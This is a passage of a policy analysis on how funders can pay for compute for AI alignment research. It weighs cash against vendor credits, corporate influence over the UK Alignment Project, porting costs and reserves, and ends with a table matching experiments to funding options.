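At the launch, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that the project's "heavy reliance on corporate partners" raised questions about its independence. That reliance has since grown, with OpenAI's £5.6 million making up about a fifth of the £27 million. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) discussed the new money alongside questions about digital sovereignty. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the cloud companies have a financial interest in how the AI companies are seen.

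OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of projects AISI can fund after expert review. The dates support this for the first round, since full proposals were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. OpenAI also argues that the field needs independent teams whose ideas may not fit any company's plans. That is a good reason to pay for such work, but it doesn't prevent a donor from favouring the ideas it likes.

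The reply would be weaker for a later round, because AISI's application guidance lets each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. AISI uses an assessment panel separate from the staff who help applicants and checks for conflicts of interest. Those safeguards protect AISI's own judgement, but a company could still decline to support a project that threatened its interests and leave others to pay for it.

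Credits also give a vendor more power over research than the same amount of cash, because selection isn't the only way the vendor can influence the work. A company that gives AISI cash has no control over an experiment once it starts, whereas AWS can cancel research credits at any time and forbids users to bypass the safety filters of models it hosts.

For closed models, however, refusing credit does little for a researcher's independence, because Anthropic or OpenAI can also close the account of someone who pays full price. According to City AM, AISI's own tests of leading models depended on voluntary access and didn't include the models' parameters or training data. A funder who cares about independence should focus on getting a written agreement about access and publication, which would help much more than paying for the compute. The choice matters more with open-weight models. The researcher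 can run them anywhere, so using compute from an unrelated source removes the vendor's influence.

Uses of credit also differ in risk. Suppose a company's donated model both writes the training stories for a study and judges the results. A team can repeat part of the judging with an open-weight model at little cost and report any difference. Replacing the judge is much harder when the study's main finding is about that company's own product.

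A funder can test whether the team could still finish and publish if the vendor saw the main result and withdrew its support that day. A study of AWS's safety filters on AWS credit fails this test, so the funder should pay for it in cash or arrange public compute. An interpretability study of Llama on the same credit passes if the team has copied its data elsewhere and can pay to repeat the decisive runs. Funders may also restrict publication. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, so a grantee should settle them with the funder before the work starts.

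### What a funder can pay for

**Cash for rented GPUs** is the fastest and simplest option, and for most studies it is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lists cloud computing as an eligible cost, and other funders can do the same. One grant can also serve several teams. Manifund's *4 different projects* requests compute money for four alignment projects with 11 full-time researchers, with the nonprofit FAR handling the funds. A shared budget lets one project use what another doesn't. The budget should include a margin for price rises, since H100-hours budgeted in January would have cost about a third more by October.

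Top-up grants for the charges that donated compute doesn't cover bring the highest return, but only for researchers who already hold quota. A $500 grant could make $11,750 worth of compute usable. Because TRC's public form is closed, few new applicants will need a top-up in December 2026, so a small fund that pays within days would be enough. The fund could also pay for the storage and downloads that academic TPU awards don't cover.

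**Porting help** saves money when several projects share the code. If one engineer ports a common training library for $6,000 and four teams each spend $1,000 adapting it, the total is $10,000, compared with $24,000 if each team ported it separately. A funder should first pay for a two-day trial on Colab, about $800 at the rate assumed here, to check that the code runs at a useful speed before anyone commits to three weeks of work. Coding agents may considerably lower the labour cost for standard fine-tuning, which would also lower the break-even point.

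A reserve protects a project if its donor closes the programme or cuts the grant. It should cover the cost of finishing on rented GPUs, which for the example above is at most $11,750, or about $15,900 if prices rose by another 35%. Separate reserves for ten such projects would total $117,500. If each project had a one-in-five chance of losing its chips, independently of the others, a shared reserve for three projects ($35,250) would cover every project that lost its chips about 88% of the time.

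The risks are not independent, though, because one decision at Google could affect every project on its chips. A funder should size the reserve to cover the largest group of projects that depends on a single programme. If eight of the ten use TRC, the funder should either hold about $94,000 or put fewer projects on TRC. Staggering start dates also helps, because finished projects no longer need cover.

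Grantees often can't hold the reserve themselves. AISI's cost guidance excludes contingency costs, so an Alignment Project grantee could not have budgeted for a programme's closure. Grantees could ask AISI for more money, but it wasn't guaranteed. A funder can do better by promising in the grant letter to pay for a stated number of GPU-hours if a named programme closes, and by keeping the money until then. AISI also excludes contributions in kind, so a grantee can't charge the value of free TPU time to the grant. It requires applicants to declare other funding, and for a vendor credit they would do best to give the hours and expiry date as well as the face value.

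### Choosing by experiment, deadline and code base

At the October price, if the code already runs on the donor's chips, free compute saves money above about 180 H100-hours, the amount that $500 would rent. If porting costs $6,000, the threshold rises to about 2,400 hours. A month of 64 v5e chips supplies the equivalent of only about 3,900 H100-hours, so porting for a single v5e grant makes sense only within a narrow range. A Trillium grant of the same size supplies about 18,000, which makes the range much wider.

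The table assumes the funder has confirmed that the programme is open. AWS and Google both decide on research credits too slowly for projects with near deadlines.

| Experiment | Deadline | Code base | What to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying closed models | Any | API calls | Cash, or the developer's credit if the study doesn't judge that developer |
| Probes and other work under 180 H100-hours | Any | Any | Cash, at most about $500 |
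| Fine-tuning study of about 1,000 H100-hours | Under three months | PyTorch on GPUs | Cash, about $2,740 |
| The same study | Six months or more | PyTorch on GPUs | AWS credit for GPU machines, with cash ready if AWS refuses |
| The same study | Any | Already runs on TPUs | Existing TPU quota plus a $500 top-up, with cash ready as a reserve |
| Sweeps of 2,400 to 18,000 H100-hours | Six months or more | Standard PyTorch or JAX | A two-day trial, then porting help and a reserve if the team has Trillium quota; otherwise cash |
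| The same sweeps | Any | Depends on custom GPU kernels | Cash, unless several later projects will reuse the port |
| Pretraining, about 20,000 H100-hours per run | A year or more | JAX, or PyTorch that scales to many chips | Public supercomputer time first, then a vendor award; about $55,000 in cash per run otherwise |
| Tests of a cloud company's own models or filters | Any | Any | Cash or public compute, plus written permission to test and publish |
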